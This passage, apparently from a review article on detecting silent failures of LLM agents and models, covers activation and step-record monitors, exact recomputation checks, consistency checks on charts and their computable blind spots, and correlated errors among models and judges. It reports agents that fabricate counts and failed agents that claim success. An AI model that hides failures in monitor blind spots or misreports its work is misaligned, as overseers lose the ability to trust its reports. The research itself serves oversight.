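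### How many trusted runs, and how clean?

The detector needs few trusted runs to rank runs well. In the 165-run set, which contains 21 successes, the AUROC of activations stayed between 0.81 and 0.84 even when as few as five successes served as the reference. Setting a reliable alarm threshold requires more trusted runs. With 21, a false-alarm rate of 10% means that about two exceed the threshold, so one unusual run can shift it noticeably. At that setting, activations flagged 56% of the failures and the combined score flagged 63%. If only 5% of runs failed, about three in four alarms from the combined score would be false.

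An operator may also mistake some failures for successes. When Naagarajan and Streif mixed failed runs into the trusted set until they made up 30% of it, the AUROC of activations hardly changed (from 0.842 to 0.849), but the AUROC of text distance fell from 0.857 to 0.753. This is probably because most steps of an omission are normal, so a failed run barely moves an average taken over steps, while the text signal has only one vector per run, so a failed run contributes its give-up message in full.

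Naagarajan and Streif also tried the detector on arithmetic and financial questions, where a silent failure is a confident wrong answer. Activations ranked failures better than text distance in six of seven tests, with AUROCs mostly between 0.65 and 0.81. In the seventh, text distance did slightly better, 0.67 to 0.63. Detection was generally weaker than on τ-bench, perhaps because a model about to give a wrong number is in much the same state as one about to give the right number.

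### Finding the step that went wrong

The same idea can help someone investigate a run already known to have failed. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, trained a small model on about 100 successful runs to reconstruct how activations change from step to step. In a failed run, the model marks the steps where the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold, set so that 20% of the steps in held-out successful runs also exceed it.

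On 88 failed runs with hand-marked faulty steps, the model found 48% of those steps, and 44% of the steps it marked were faulty. Its F1 score, which combines the two shares, was 0.435, compared with 0.212 for GPT-4o and 0.181 for GPT-5 when they were asked to find the faults. A standard anomaly detector that looked at each step separately reached 0.411, so most of the gain over GPT-4o and GPT-5 does not depend on modelling the sequence. Yeh and colleagues did not test whether their method can tell failed runs from good ones.

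Scores for finding the faulty step can mislead in the same way as length. On one set of retail failures, Naagarajan and Streif found the right step 96% of the time by always choosing the last one, while activation distance found it 12% of the time. Where no action had put the goal out of reach, the answer key marked the step where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end. On failures where replay confirmed a decisive step, the best fixed rule of this kind did no better than chance.

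### A monitor that reads only step records

Many operators use a closed model through an API and cannot see its activations. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) tested a monitor that uses only a record of each step. The record contains a numerical summary of the text, the model's uncertainty about its words, and details such as the tool, the length of the output and whether an error occurred. Removing the uncertainty values did not change the monitor's AUROC.

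The monitor learns from trusted runs to predict the next step's record from the steps so far. It uses an echo-state network, which has fixed random connections and fits only the final calculation to data. Fitting took 1.7 seconds. For each new step, the monitor calculates its prediction error and adds unusually large errors to a running total, which grows only when large errors persist. Mousist used a similar total for satellite images. The monitor keeps separate totals for the text, the uncertainty and the action details, because an average over all the numbers could hide a change in one group. It raises an alarm when the largest total exceeds a threshold set on trusted runs held out from fitting.

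Dubey collected 2,823 runs in 25 datasets, using small Qwen and Llama models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and inserted most of the failures deliberately. Detection in nine of the datasets varied widely:

| Inserted failure | Share of runs flagged |
|---|---|
| Agent repeats the same actions | 48–100% |
| Tool errors follow one another | 17–100% |
| Agent abruptly switches to another goal | 66–86% in four of five datasets |
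| Tool returns malformed data | 5–50% |
| Search returns the wrong document | 0–20% |

The monitor works best when a fault changes what the agent does. If a search returns the wrong document and the agent summarises it as usual, the step records look normal. Dubey added features that compare each tool result with the query and check for damaged text, which raised detection of content faults from 27% to 58% across ten datasets. They do not help with a plausible wrong value, such as a price of $68 instead of $86, which no monitor could recognise from the step records alone.

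Accumulating errors also takes time. The monitor detected 40 percentage points more failures than a simple distance measure that treats each step separately when a run continued for at least nine steps after the fault, but only 9 points more when it continued for three or fewer. On 1,882 runs from another project, the monitor ranked failures fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.745, but flagged only 4.8% of them at a threshold meant to flag 5% of good runs. In 61% of those failures, the run ended within three steps of the fault. If an agent works normally until it makes a false claim in its last message, the monitor has even fewer errors to accumulate.

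Failures that nobody had inserted were harder to detect. Among 30 ordinary runs at a high temperature, 11 failed. In seven, the agent stopped without giving an answer. Dubey caught all seven, with no false alarms, using a five-line program that checks whether the last step is empty or contains only a tool call. In three others, the agent invented a count, and the monitors caught only one of these. They also raised false alarms on 36% of good runs, even after Dubey recalibrated them for the higher temperature. A follow-up with 55 runs produced only two possible fabrications, too few to measure how often the monitors catch them.

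### A new model needs new trusted runs

The monitor did not transfer from one model to another. Dubey calibrated it on Qwen2.5-7B and applied it to Llama-3.1-8B with the same tasks, tools and inserted faults. The AUROC was 0.527, close to chance, and the monitor flagged 75% of good runs. Recalibrating it on good Llama runs raised the AUROC to 0.885, so the failures were detectable, but the baseline from Qwen did not match Llama's normal behavior.

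Smaller changes to the agent matter less. When Naagarajan and Streif made the same agent sample its words more randomly, their detector's AUROC fell from 0.818 to 0.793, and new trusted runs raised it to 0.814. Recalculating a reference is quick in both systems, but after a model update the operator first has to collect new runs and find out which succeeded. Until then, the old threshold does not guarantee the chosen false-alarm rate.

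Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues ran Dubey's published monitor on 67,074 coding runs by a much larger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B. The monitor's AUROC was between 0.44 and 0.55 during the first thirty steps and between 0.58 and 0.60 later. On the same runs, a published predictor trained with failure labels also stayed near chance within each task for the first five steps, so Dubey's monitor was not unusually bad.

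Agent strength may explain part of this. Across 17 models in another dataset, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that more capable models' failures were harder to predict from the run. Within tasks, their predictor's AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model but only 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. Weak agents may loop and pile up errors before they fail, whereas strong agents tend to fail in runs that look like their successes. Most of the encouraging results for one-class monitors come from small models, so they may overstate how well the method works on current models.

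### Recomputing the answer from tool results

For some tasks, the harness can check the answer exactly. If an agent has to look up several prices and report the total, a program can add up the prices that the tools returned and compare the sum with the agent's answer. Dubey tested this check, together with a coverage check that confirms the agent made every tool call the task requires. On the same runs, they compare with the monitor as follows:

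| Method | Failures caught | Good runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputed total | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Recomputed total and coverage check | 96% | 0 of 63 |
| Monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 (17%) |

The exact checks need no trusted runs and no threshold, so a change of model does not invalidate them. They caught all 110 failures in runs by Llama-3.1-8B and flagged none of the 10 good runs. They also caught all 26 fabrications in a set of runs that Dubey designed to provoke fabrication.

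Dubey wrote the checks after looking at failures in the runs in the table, so the table's results favour the checks. On 120 later runs with new tasks, recomputation alone caught 54% of the failures, and recomputation with the coverage check caught 93%. Neither check flagged any of the 64 good runs, though the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 5%.

These checks work only where someone can specify the calculation and the required calls. They would not help with a request such as "Find me a suitable hotel", which has no total to recompute. They also do not verify the tool results, so a correct sum of wrong prices would pass.

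Another of Dubey's checks compares each tool result with the forms that the tool can return, much like Panthi and Abdelfattah's contracts. It flagged none of 1,825 good runs and 46% of runs with corrupted content, nearly always within one step of the fault. It also flagged 44% of loops, but detected none of the other inserted failures.

### Where the judge and the monitor differ

Dubey also tested a judge based on Gemini 2.5 Flash on a labelled sample, where it detected 55% of the failures and flagged 5% of the good runs. The judge caught all 21 cases in which the agent had switched to another goal, but only 18% of the cases with corrupted content. The monitor caught all the corrupted-content cases in the same dataset, but its poor results elsewhere on wrong documents and malformed data suggest that its success depends on the kind of corruption.

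A judge that evaluates meaning can detect when an agent is answering the wrong question. It has less evidence of failure when the text is coherent but the data behind it are damaged. Damaged data may still change the pattern of the agent's later steps, which a comparison with earlier successful runs could detect. Using both methods could therefore catch more failures than either alone.

To save money, an operator might call the judge only when the monitor flags a possible failure. Dubey simulated this arrangement with artificial step records. Assuming a judge that detects 90% of failures, the combination found 82% as many failures as a judge that checked every step. When the simulation used the judge's measured detection and false-alarm rates instead, the figure fell to 43%, although the combination needed only 6% as many judge calls. An operator who assumes a good judge may therefore greatly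 overestimate how many failures the combination will catch.

### Repairing a flagged run

An alarm is more useful if the agent can then correct its mistake. Dubey took 55 wrong runs that the exact checks had flagged, returned each to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts, and let it continue from there. Some agents received an extra instruction:

| Instruction for the new attempt | Runs repaired |
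|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Use the calculator | 28% |
| Check the work again | 36% |
| What the check found, with the values | 36% |
| Which check failed, without values | 45% |

The 16% is the rate at which a fresh attempt succeeds by luck. Naming the failed check did clearly better, and was the only instruction whose advantage remained significant after Dubey corrected for testing several instructions. Supplying the values did not help further, although 26 of the 55 messages that included them contained the correct total. Over all 120 runs, naming the failed check raised the success rate from 52% to 73%. It did not turn any correct runs into failures, because the checks had not flagged any correct runs.

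Repair after an alarm from the behavioural monitor worked less well. In a test with 25 runs and five kinds of inserted failure, a retry fixed four of the five runs in which the agent had switched goals and none of the others. When a tool was broken, the agent fetched the same bad result again. Agents stuck in a loop still failed, but the harness stopped them after 10 steps instead of 30.

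## Which errors pass every consistency check?

Some errors pass a consistency check however often a monitor repeats it. The count identity still holds when a catalogue accepts near matches. If an agent reads the last row of a table instead of the largest value, its answer still doubles when the monitor doubles every value. These errors pass because they affect all the compared views alike, and the set of such errors is the checks' shared blind spot. *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) shows how to compute this set in advance for certain kinds of error.

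The theory and tests concern vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The models answer questions about charts. Charts suit this purpose because researchers can change the underlying table, redraw the chart with a program and calculate how the right answer should change.

### The error as a function

If the correct answer to a question about a chart is a, the model outputs e(a), where the function e describes its error. A model that reads charts perfectly has e(a) = a, and one that always adds 10 to the correct answer has e(a) = a + 10. Khanbayov and Kurban call an error systematic if e stays the same when the chart's colours, fonts and other styling change.

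An edit to the data changes the correct answer from a to S(a). Doubling every value, for example, gives S(a) = 2a. The check then takes four steps:

1. Ask about the original chart. The model answers e(a).
2. Apply S to that answer, which gives S(e(a)), the answer that the check requires after the edit.
3. Redraw the chart with the edited data and ask again. The correct answer is now S(a), so the model answers e(S(a)).
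4. Measure the distance between the two results, called the residual.

residual = distance between e(S(a)) and S(e(a))

The monitor can calculate the residual from the model's two answers and the rule S, without being given a. The residual is zero exactly when e(S(a)) = S(e(a)), which means that the error and the edit commute, giving the same result in either order. An edit therefore fails to detect a systematic error exactly when the two commute.

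Suppose the correct answer is 40 and the model adds 10 to every value, so it answers 50:

| Change to the chart | Correct answer | Model's answer | Answer the check requires | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New colours and fonts | 40 | 50 | 50 | Pass |
| Add 10 to the data | 50 | 60 | 60 | Pass |
| Double the data | 80 | 90 | 100 | Fail |

Restyling the chart should leave the answer unchanged, so it is an invariance check with S(a) = a. Every function commutes with this identity map. The model would answer 50 in every style and look perfectly reliable.

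The check also needs a tolerance, which Khanbayov and Kurban set at 5% for numerical answers. The answers of 90 and 100 differ by 10%, so the check fails, as it should. If the correct answer were 400, the same error of 10 would give 410 for the original chart and 810 after doubling. The check requires 820, but the difference is only 1.2%, so the error would pass. Widening the tolerance can enlarge the blind spot but never shrink it.

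### Several edits together

A set of edits misses an error only if every edit in the set misses it. The undetectable systematic errors are therefore those that commute with every edit, and together they form what mathematicians call the joint centralizer of the edits. Adding another edit either shrinks the joint centralizer or leaves it unchanged.

Adding an invariance check does not change the blind spot, the set of systematic errors that pass every check. Restyling a chart, for example, should leave the answer the same, so S(a) = a. Every systematic error commutes with this S, so the check rules out no further errors. Khanbayov and Kurban conclude that combining invariance checks with one another or with data edits cannot repair the blind spot.

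This conclusion depends on their definition of a systematic error. Reversing the rows of a table is an invariance check, yet it exposes an agent that always reads the last row. That agent's error depends on the order of the table as well as on the correct answer, so no single function e describes it. An invariance check can expose only errors that depend on what it changes.

### Two edits that expose every affine error

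An affine error multiplies the correct answer by a constant and adds another:

e(a) = αa + β

A reader makes an affine error when it reports αx + β instead of the correct value x. For example, it might add 10 (α = 1, β = 10), double everything (α = 2, β = 0) or always give the same number (α = 0). Khanbayov and Kurban prove that two edits expose every affine error except those small enough to fall within the tolerance. The first edit multiplies the data by c ≠ 1, and the second adds δ ≠ 0.

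For the multiplication, the difference between the model's answer and the required one is:

e(ca) − c·e(a) = (αca + β) − (cαa + cβ) = β(1 − c)

Since c is not 1, this is zero only if β = 0. For the addition, the difference is:

e(a + δ) − (e(a) + δ) = (αa + αδ + β) − (αa + β + δ) = δ(α − 1)

Since δ is not 0, this is zero only if α = 1. Passing both checks therefore requires α = 1 and β = 0, which means there is no affine error. Both edits are needed, because a reader that doubles every value passes the multiplication check and a reader that adds 10 to every value passes the addition check. Neither result depends on a, so one chart is enough.

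The researchers drafted the proofs with AI assistance and checked them by machine. The appendix still has a note that they must rederive the proofs independently, but these two calculations are short enough to verify by hand.

A monitor has to apply the two edits separately. Suppose it doubles the data and adds 10 in one step to save a run, so that S(a) = 2a + 10. If the model's error is also e(a) = 2a + 10, it answers 90 when the correct answer is 40. After the edit, the correct answer is 90 and the model answers 190, which passes the check because 2 × 90 + 10 = 190. Doubling alone would have exposed the error, since the model would have answered 170 where the check required 180.

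The guarantee covers only affine errors. The agent that reads the last row passes the checks for both edits, because the last figure doubles or rises by 10 just as the largest does.

### Errors in labels

When the answer is a name, the model may confuse one label with another. Suppose a bar chart shows sales for six products, A to F, and the model always swaps A and B. If the question is which product has the highest sales and the right answer is A, its answer is B.

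To check this answer, a monitor might swap the labels A and B in the chart. The tallest bar is now labeled B, so the model outputs A. Applying the same swap to the first answer, B, also gives A, so the model passes the check even though both its answers are wrong.

A consistency check that swaps A and B misses every relabelling that either leaves those two labels unchanged or exchanges them. There are 4! = 24 ways to rearrange the other four labels, so the check misses 2 × 24 = 48 of the 720 possible relabellings.

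A cycle that renames A to B, B to C and so on, with F becoming A, catches more errors. The tallest bar again gets the label B and the model again outputs A, but the check now requires C, because the cycle renames B to C. Only six relabellings commute with this cycle, namely those that move every label by the same number of places. This count and the swap's 48 both include the relabelling that changes nothing, so the cycle misses 5 errors and the swap misses 47.

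With m labels, the counts are 2(m − 2)! for a swap and m for a cycle. The swap has the smaller blind spot at three labels, the two are equal at four, and the cycle has the smaller one at five or more.

In their abstract, Khanbayov and Kurban claim that no set of swaps can expose every relabelling, but their proof covers only swaps of one fixed pair. Their own theorem shows that swapping different pairs exposes more relabellings. If neither a swap of A and B nor a swap of B and C exposes a relabelling, it must map each pair to itself. B belongs to both pairs, so it stays in place, and so do A and C. Only the other three labels can change, which leaves six relabellings, as many as with the cycle. Swapping each of the five neighbouring pairs in turn leaves only the relabelling that changes nothing. So does combining the cycle with a single swap of A and B, which needs only two edits.

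### Detection on generated charts

Khanbayov and Kurban tested three small open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL2-8B, on generated charts of six types. The main model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answered 900 questions and the other two answered 1,500 each. They also redrew each chart in eight styles, and counted a wrong answer as a confident error if the model gave the same answer on at least six of the eight redrawn charts. The main model made 97 such errors.

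Before measuring, they predicted which edits would detect these errors. For the main model, the results were:

| Edit | Prediction | Confident errors detected |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the values | High | 57 of 64 (89%) |
| Add to the values | High | 48 of 64 (75%) |
| Delete the largest item | Partial | 4 of 24 (17%) |
| Swap two labels | Almost none | 2 of 31 (6%) |
| Change the range of the axis | None | 13 of 97 (13%) |

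The two numerical edits did significantly better than the label swap and the axis change on all three models. Changing the axis leaves the right answer unchanged, so in theory it should detect no systematic errors. But it did detect them in 13 cases, so the model's error must have changed along with the axis in those cases.

Which edits detect the most errors also depends on the mistakes a model makes. Swapping labels detected 52.5% of InternVL2-8B's confident errors, mostly on charts with grouped bars, where the model seems to have confused labels more often. An older study of classifiers (programs that sort data into categories), cited by Khanbayov and Kurban, found the opposite ranking, with relabelling detecting the most faults and affine changes among the fewest. An operator therefore needs some idea of how the model fails to pick edits.

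To turn the edits into a monitor, the researchers calculated the share of edits that each answer passed and flagged answers that scored below 0.5. Each chart had between one and three edits, including the axis change. The table compares this score with other methods, each set to flag 14% of correct answers:

| Method | Confident errors flagged |
|---|---|
| Share of data edits passed | 53.6% |
| Probability the model gave its own words | 25.8% |
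| Agreement between repeated answers | 23.1% |
| Agreement between restyled charts | 0% |

The zero for restyling follows from Khanbayov and Kurban's definition of confident errors as those on which the answers agree across restyled charts. A related method that also rewords the question flagged none of 10 confident errors, which is some independent evidence, but from a very small sample. The result for repeated answers comes from only 39 confident errors.

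Averaging the edits also weakened the monitor. The model failed at least one edit on 69 of the 97 errors, but the average score flagged only 52. If a chart has only the axis change and one other edit, a model that passes the first and fails the second scores exactly 0.5, which is not below the threshold. On two of the three datasets, raising the threshold to 0.70 increased detection from 50.0% to 69.0% but also raised the false-alarm rate from 4.0% to 13.8%.

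That 4.0% false-alarm rate is hard to reconcile with the 14% reported across all three datasets at the same 0.5 threshold. Both figures could be right only if the rate on the remaining dataset was about 34%, although the model was similarly accurate on all three. The detection rates may be correct, but the false-alarm rate that accompanies them is uncertain.

Detection varied sharply by chart type. The score flagged all 37 confident errors on pie charts, where the model tended to misread quantities, but only 1 of 30 on grouped bar charts. The average of 53.6% therefore greatly overstates how well the score works on grouped bar charts.

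### The 200 errors labelled by hand

Choosing errors by their agreement across styles favours the theory, because these errors are already known to be stable. Khanbayov and Kurban therefore took 200 wrong answers from all three models without regard to agreement and classified them by hand, labelling 151 as affine and 49 as confusions between labels. As the theory predicted, the edits detected a larger share of the affine errors (92.1%) than of the confusions (29.8%).

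This removes the selection problem but gives only limited support for the affine model, because the researchers did the labelling themselves and any single wrong number fits some affine function. Reading 40 as 50, for example, could mean adding 10 or multiplying by 1.25. Showing that an error is affine would require finding the same α and β across several charts.

Some alarms may also occur simply because the edited charts are easier to read. The models were 3.8 to 8.4 percentage points more accurate after the addition edit than on the original charts, and 6.9 to 12.5 points more accurate after the deletion. If a model misreads the original chart but reads the edited one correctly, its answers conflict and the monitor flags a real mistake. Such alarms are useful, but the theory does not explain them, because the error appears in only one of the two views.

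### Two claims that the numbers do not support

Khanbayov and Kurban compared the cycle with the swap on 150 charts with six categories. The swap flagged 8 charts (5.3%) and the cycle flagged 66 (44.0%), about eight times as many. The formula gives 48 undetectable relabellings for the swap and 6 for the cycle, also a ratio of eight, and they call the two ratios a close match.

The match between the two eights is a coincidence, because the ratios measure different things. The formula gives the number of errors that an edit misses, not the share it detects. If all 719 wrong relabellings were equally likely and a monitor tested every label, the detection rates would hardly differ, at 93% for the swap and 99% for the cycle. In the experiment, the swap failed to flag 142 charts and the cycle 84, a ratio of 1.7.

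The experiment supports using the cycle on charts like these. Of the 62 charts that only one edit flagged, the cycle flagged 60. But the researchers report no false-alarm rate for either edit, and the swap could flag more charts than the cycle with another model. For example, a model whose only mistake was to move every label one place along would always pass the cycle, but the swap could reveal the mistake.

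The other discrepancy concerns how well the monitor ranks all answers, not just confident errors. In the results table, the AUROC is 0.881 for the data edits and 0.788 for agreement between restyled charts. But in the text, Khanbayov and Kurban write that restyling has the higher AUROC, and later that their score has a lower AUROC than a baseline. The table is probably right, because they use the same 0.788 elsewhere to calculate an improvement, and the data edits also do better on a second measure in the table.

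Taking the lower of the two scores raised the AUROC to 0.906. Restyling cannot expose systematic errors, but if the table is correct, it still adds some information, presumably because some of the models' errors depend on style.

### Charts from outside the generator

Real charts rarely come with their data, so in a pilot on 218 charts from the benchmark ChartQA, Khanbayov and Kurban had one model extract the table from each image, then redrew the chart with its values doubled. GPT-4o answered 61.3% of the questions correctly and gave inconsistent answers on 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 76.7% correctly and was inconsistent on 22.0%.

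They do not report how many of the inconsistent answers were wrong. Since GPT-4o gave wrong answers on 38.7% of the charts, the check must have flagged correct answers on at least 8.8% of all charts. A few questions were about counts, which do not double with the data, but these were too rare to explain the 8.8%. The pilot therefore shows that the check can run on real charts, but not how well it detects errors there.

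### When the answers are random

The theory assumes that the model makes the same error before and after the edit. Khanbayov and Kurban turned off random sampling in their main tests, but agents in deployment often run with it on.

Suppose a model mistakenly adds 10 to its answer on half of its attempts, and the correct answer is 40. A monitor changes the data so that the correct answer rises by 10, then checks that the model's answer rises by the same amount. If the model makes the mistake both times, it answers 50 and then 60, and passes. If it makes the mistake only the first time, it answers 50 twice, and the monitor raises an alarm. If it makes the mistake only the second time, it answers 40 and then 60, and the monitor raises an alarm even though the first answer was correct. Randomness can therefore expose errors that the check would otherwise miss, but it also causes false alarms.

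The theory covers one kind of randomness, where the error varies between questions but stays fixed within each. The chance of detecting an error is then one minus the probability that it commutes with every edit. For a model that answers the same question differently each time, Khanbayov and Kurban suggest using the average residual, but only as a conjecture.

In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) analyze random answers directly, but only for agreement between answers to restyled charts. They assume that these answers are drawn independently from the same distribution. Under that assumption, agreement on a wrong answer can be high only if that particular answer is very common.

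The limit on how common a wrong answer can be depends on L, the total probability of all wrong answers divided by the probability of the most common wrong answer. No wrong answer can have a probability above 1/L. When the errors split evenly between two wrong answers, L is 2 and the limit is 50%, so 80% agreement over many charts would indicate that the answer is right. When all errors fall on a single wrong answer, L is 1, and even full agreement doesn't show that the answer is right.

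On generated charts where the most common answer was wrong, the median L ranged from 1.33 to 1.50 across models. These medians correspond to a limit of 67% to 75% agreement on a wrong answer, but half of the cases had a lower L and so could show higher agreement. Estimating L also requires labels, so an operator would have to measure it on charts with known answers and hope the value holds for other charts.

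The independence assumption fails for a bias that does not depend on style. If a model always misreads logarithmic axes, it will make the same mistake on all eight restyled charts. Training can make the problem worse. When Khanbayov and Kurban trained a model on its own most common answers, its accuracy fell in all five runs. They attribute the drop to training that rewards agreement and so concentrates errors on fewer wrong answers.

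### A database that is out of date

The same reasoning applies to an agent's tools. Suppose an agent queries a copy of a catalogue that stopped updating yesterday. At that time, 120 records met condition A, and 30 of them also met B. Since then, 30 new records that meet A have arrived, including 15 that also meet B:

| Query | Out-of-date copy | Current catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 30 | 45 |
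| A and not B | 90 | 105 |
| A | 120 | 150 |

The count identity holds in both columns (30 + 90 = 120 and 45 + 105 = 150). It tests whether the counts could all come from one set of records, and yesterday's counts do. Checks on filters, lists and parameter names also pass, because the copy applies every request correctly. Repeating the run, rewording the task or using another model would give 30 again, as long as each run queries the same copy.

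Dip and colleagues argue that if an API answers every query from the same false set of records, no check built from its own answers can reveal the problem, so the monitor needs an independent source. Their conclusion also covers an out-of-date copy of the records, although they did not test one.

Linked queries change only the question. A monitor that can also edit the data could add a test record that meets A and B, then repeat the query and check that the count has risen by one. The correct count rises from 45 to 46, but the old copy still returns 30 instead of 31. Dip and colleagues list, but did not test, a check of this kind, in which a read must return what the harness has just written. The check requires permission to write to the live catalogue, and other users might mistake the test record for a real one.

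Even this check misses some faulty copies. Suppose a copy receives new records normally but permanently lacks 15 old ones that meet both conditions. It returns 30 before the test record arrives and 31 afterwards, so it passes. This happens because losing 15 records commutes with adding one, just as reading every value 10 too high commutes with adding 10 to the data. Doubling the data would expose the gap, but the operator can't double a live catalogue for a test. They would have to compare the copy with the original or with another record of what it should contain.

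## How often do two models, or an agent and its judge, make the same mistake?

An operator could give a task to a second model from another company instead of repeating it with the same model. If models with different training make different mistakes, one model's error would show up as a disagreement.

Comparing two models' answers misses an error when both give the same wrong answer. Suppose each model gets 20% of a set of four-option questions wrong. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, both would be wrong on 4% of the questions and would choose the same wrong option on a third of those, or 1.3% of all questions. The comparison would then miss about 7% of each model's errors. Suppose instead that the models tend to fail on the same questions, so that both are wrong on 12%, and that they choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases. They would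 then share a wrong answer on 7.2% of all questions, and the comparison would miss 36% of each model's errors.

### Agreement when both models are wrong

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same option when both are wrong:

agreement = (questions with the same wrong answer) / (questions that both models get wrong)

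On a question with k options, two models that choose at random among the wrong ones agree with probability 1/(k − 1). Kim and colleagues applied the measure to published answers from two leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face and the other, HELM, by Stanford:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 0.423 | 0.127 |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 0.6 | 0.333 |

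Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than chance. On the Hugging Face data, agreement was 0.07 higher for models from the same company and 0.08 higher for models with the same base architecture. Agreement also rose with accuracy. On HELM, the fitted model predicts agreement of about 0.60 for two average models from different companies, and about 0.74 if each is one standard deviation more accurate than average.

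Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

The measure leaves out how often two models fail on the same questions, so it does not by itself give the share of errors that comparing their answers would miss. Kim and colleagues also tested how shared errors affect judging, by counting a model's answer as correct if it matched the judge model's own answer. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because the judge accepted the wrong answers it shared with them.

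*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) had earlier found the same pattern among 37 models by comparing their wrong answers on MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question. Every pair chose the same wrong answer more often than expected by chance, by at least 2.97 standard deviations and a median of 13.15. This excess is not an accident, but because both models in a typical pair missed about 4,600 of the same questions, 13 standard deviations correspond to only about six percentage points. Kim and colleagues found a much larger excess on a similar test, perhaps because they included different models.

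Bradley also looked at the seven questions on which at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of them, the answer key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. Flawed questions may therefore partly explain why agreement rises with accuracy. A very accurate model makes few real mistakes, so a larger share of its recorded errors may be correct answers marked wrong.

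### Tempting wrong answers

Using random choice as the baseline can also make two models' errors look more related than they are. If one wrong option is much more tempting than the others, both models may choose it even if they have nothing else in common. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrects for this on ten benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

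Each of 38 models answered every question five times, so two models produce 25 pairs of answers per question. The raw measure of correlated wrong answers is:

CWA = (pairs with the same wrong answer) / (pairs with at least one wrong answer)

Suppose the right answer is A. One model answers C three times and A twice, and the other answers C twice, D once and A twice. Both are right in 2 × 2 = 4 of the 25 pairs, which leaves 21 with at least one wrong answer. Both answer C in 3 × 2 = 6 pairs, so CWA is 6/21, or 0.29.

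Next, Tieman and Markou estimated how tempting the wrong options are from the other 36 models. Let h be the average probability that two wrong answers from those models coincide, and let p₁ and p₂ be the error rates of the pair under study. If their errors were independent, the expected value would be:

expected = h · p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂)

The corrected measure is the excess over this value, as a share of the largest possible excess:

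κ = (CWA − expected) / (1 − expected)

For example, with error rates of 40% and 50% and h = 0.6, the expected value is 0.6 × 0.2/0.7 = 0.17. If the pair's CWA over all questions is 0.30, κ is 0.13/0.83, or about 0.16.

The correction removes the effect of tempting options but not the effect of difficulty. Two models that fail on the same hard questions get a higher κ even if they share no particular misconception. The raw measure also matters to an operator who compares answers, because the comparison misses an error whenever both models choose the same wrong option, whether that option tempts many models or only those two.

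Tieman and Markou then tried to predict κ from how differently two models write. They collected 50 responses per model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much space a compression program saves when it compresses two models' responses together instead of separately. The saving is larger when the texts have similar patterns. They subtracted the saving that shuffled versions of the same texts also produce, so that the score reflects the order of characters and not just their frequencies.

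Pairs of models whose writing differed more shared fewer failures, but the link was weak. After controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the average rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). It was negative on all ten benchmarks, and −0.340 on GPQA-Diamond. Based on the squared correlations, difference in writing accounts for about 5% of the remaining variation in ranks on average, and 12% on GPQA-Diamond. κ was 0.167 for the group of pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 for the group with the most different, so even models that wrote very differently failed together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

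The score needs no labels, so it would be convenient for choosing a second model. But Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing models this way catches more errors, and their models answered questions without tools.

### More models and panels of judges

A majority vote among many models may not help if the models share many errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a correct answer loses the vote when more models choose the same wrong option. Without labels, an operator would not know which model was best either.

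Judges share errors too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges which of two responses was better and compared their verdicts with trusted labels. A panel of n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ carries about as much statistical information as this number of independent judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The main panel had ten judges, formed by running five small open models with two prompts each. With ρ = 0.206, the effective number of independent judges, n_eff, is 10/2.85, or 3.5. n_eff measures how precisely the panel estimates an average, not how accurate its majority verdict is.

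Stronger judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of the comparisons, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the second is also wrong on about 60% of the first one's errors, compared with 8% if they were independent. Adjusting for the difficulty of the comparisons barely changed the correlations between the frontier judges.

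The correlation between a frontier judge and a small open one was only 0.07, but a judge can differ from the others just by being less accurate. On the same comparisons, a mixed panel of 11 judges had a larger n_eff (3.83) than the three frontier judges but a slightly less accurate majority verdict, 91.5% against 93.3%. On a safety dataset, where the frontier judges were much less accurate, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of trusted examples before choosing how to combine the votes.

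A different kind of judge may still make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised scoring model. The study could not separate the possible causes, which include overlapping training data, scoring conventions missing from the instructions, and disagreement among the human raters.

### How often failed agents claim success

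These studies cover questions and short responses. When a judge reviews an agent's run, it also reads the agent's own account of what happened, and that account may be false. Advani counted how often this occurs. One dataset contains 9,876 runs by eight model families on τ²-bench, of which 1,730 failed. The other comes from AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in email, payment, music and shopping apps, and contains 1,879 failed runs by four older model families:

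| Setting | Failed runs | Share that claimed success |
|---|---|---|
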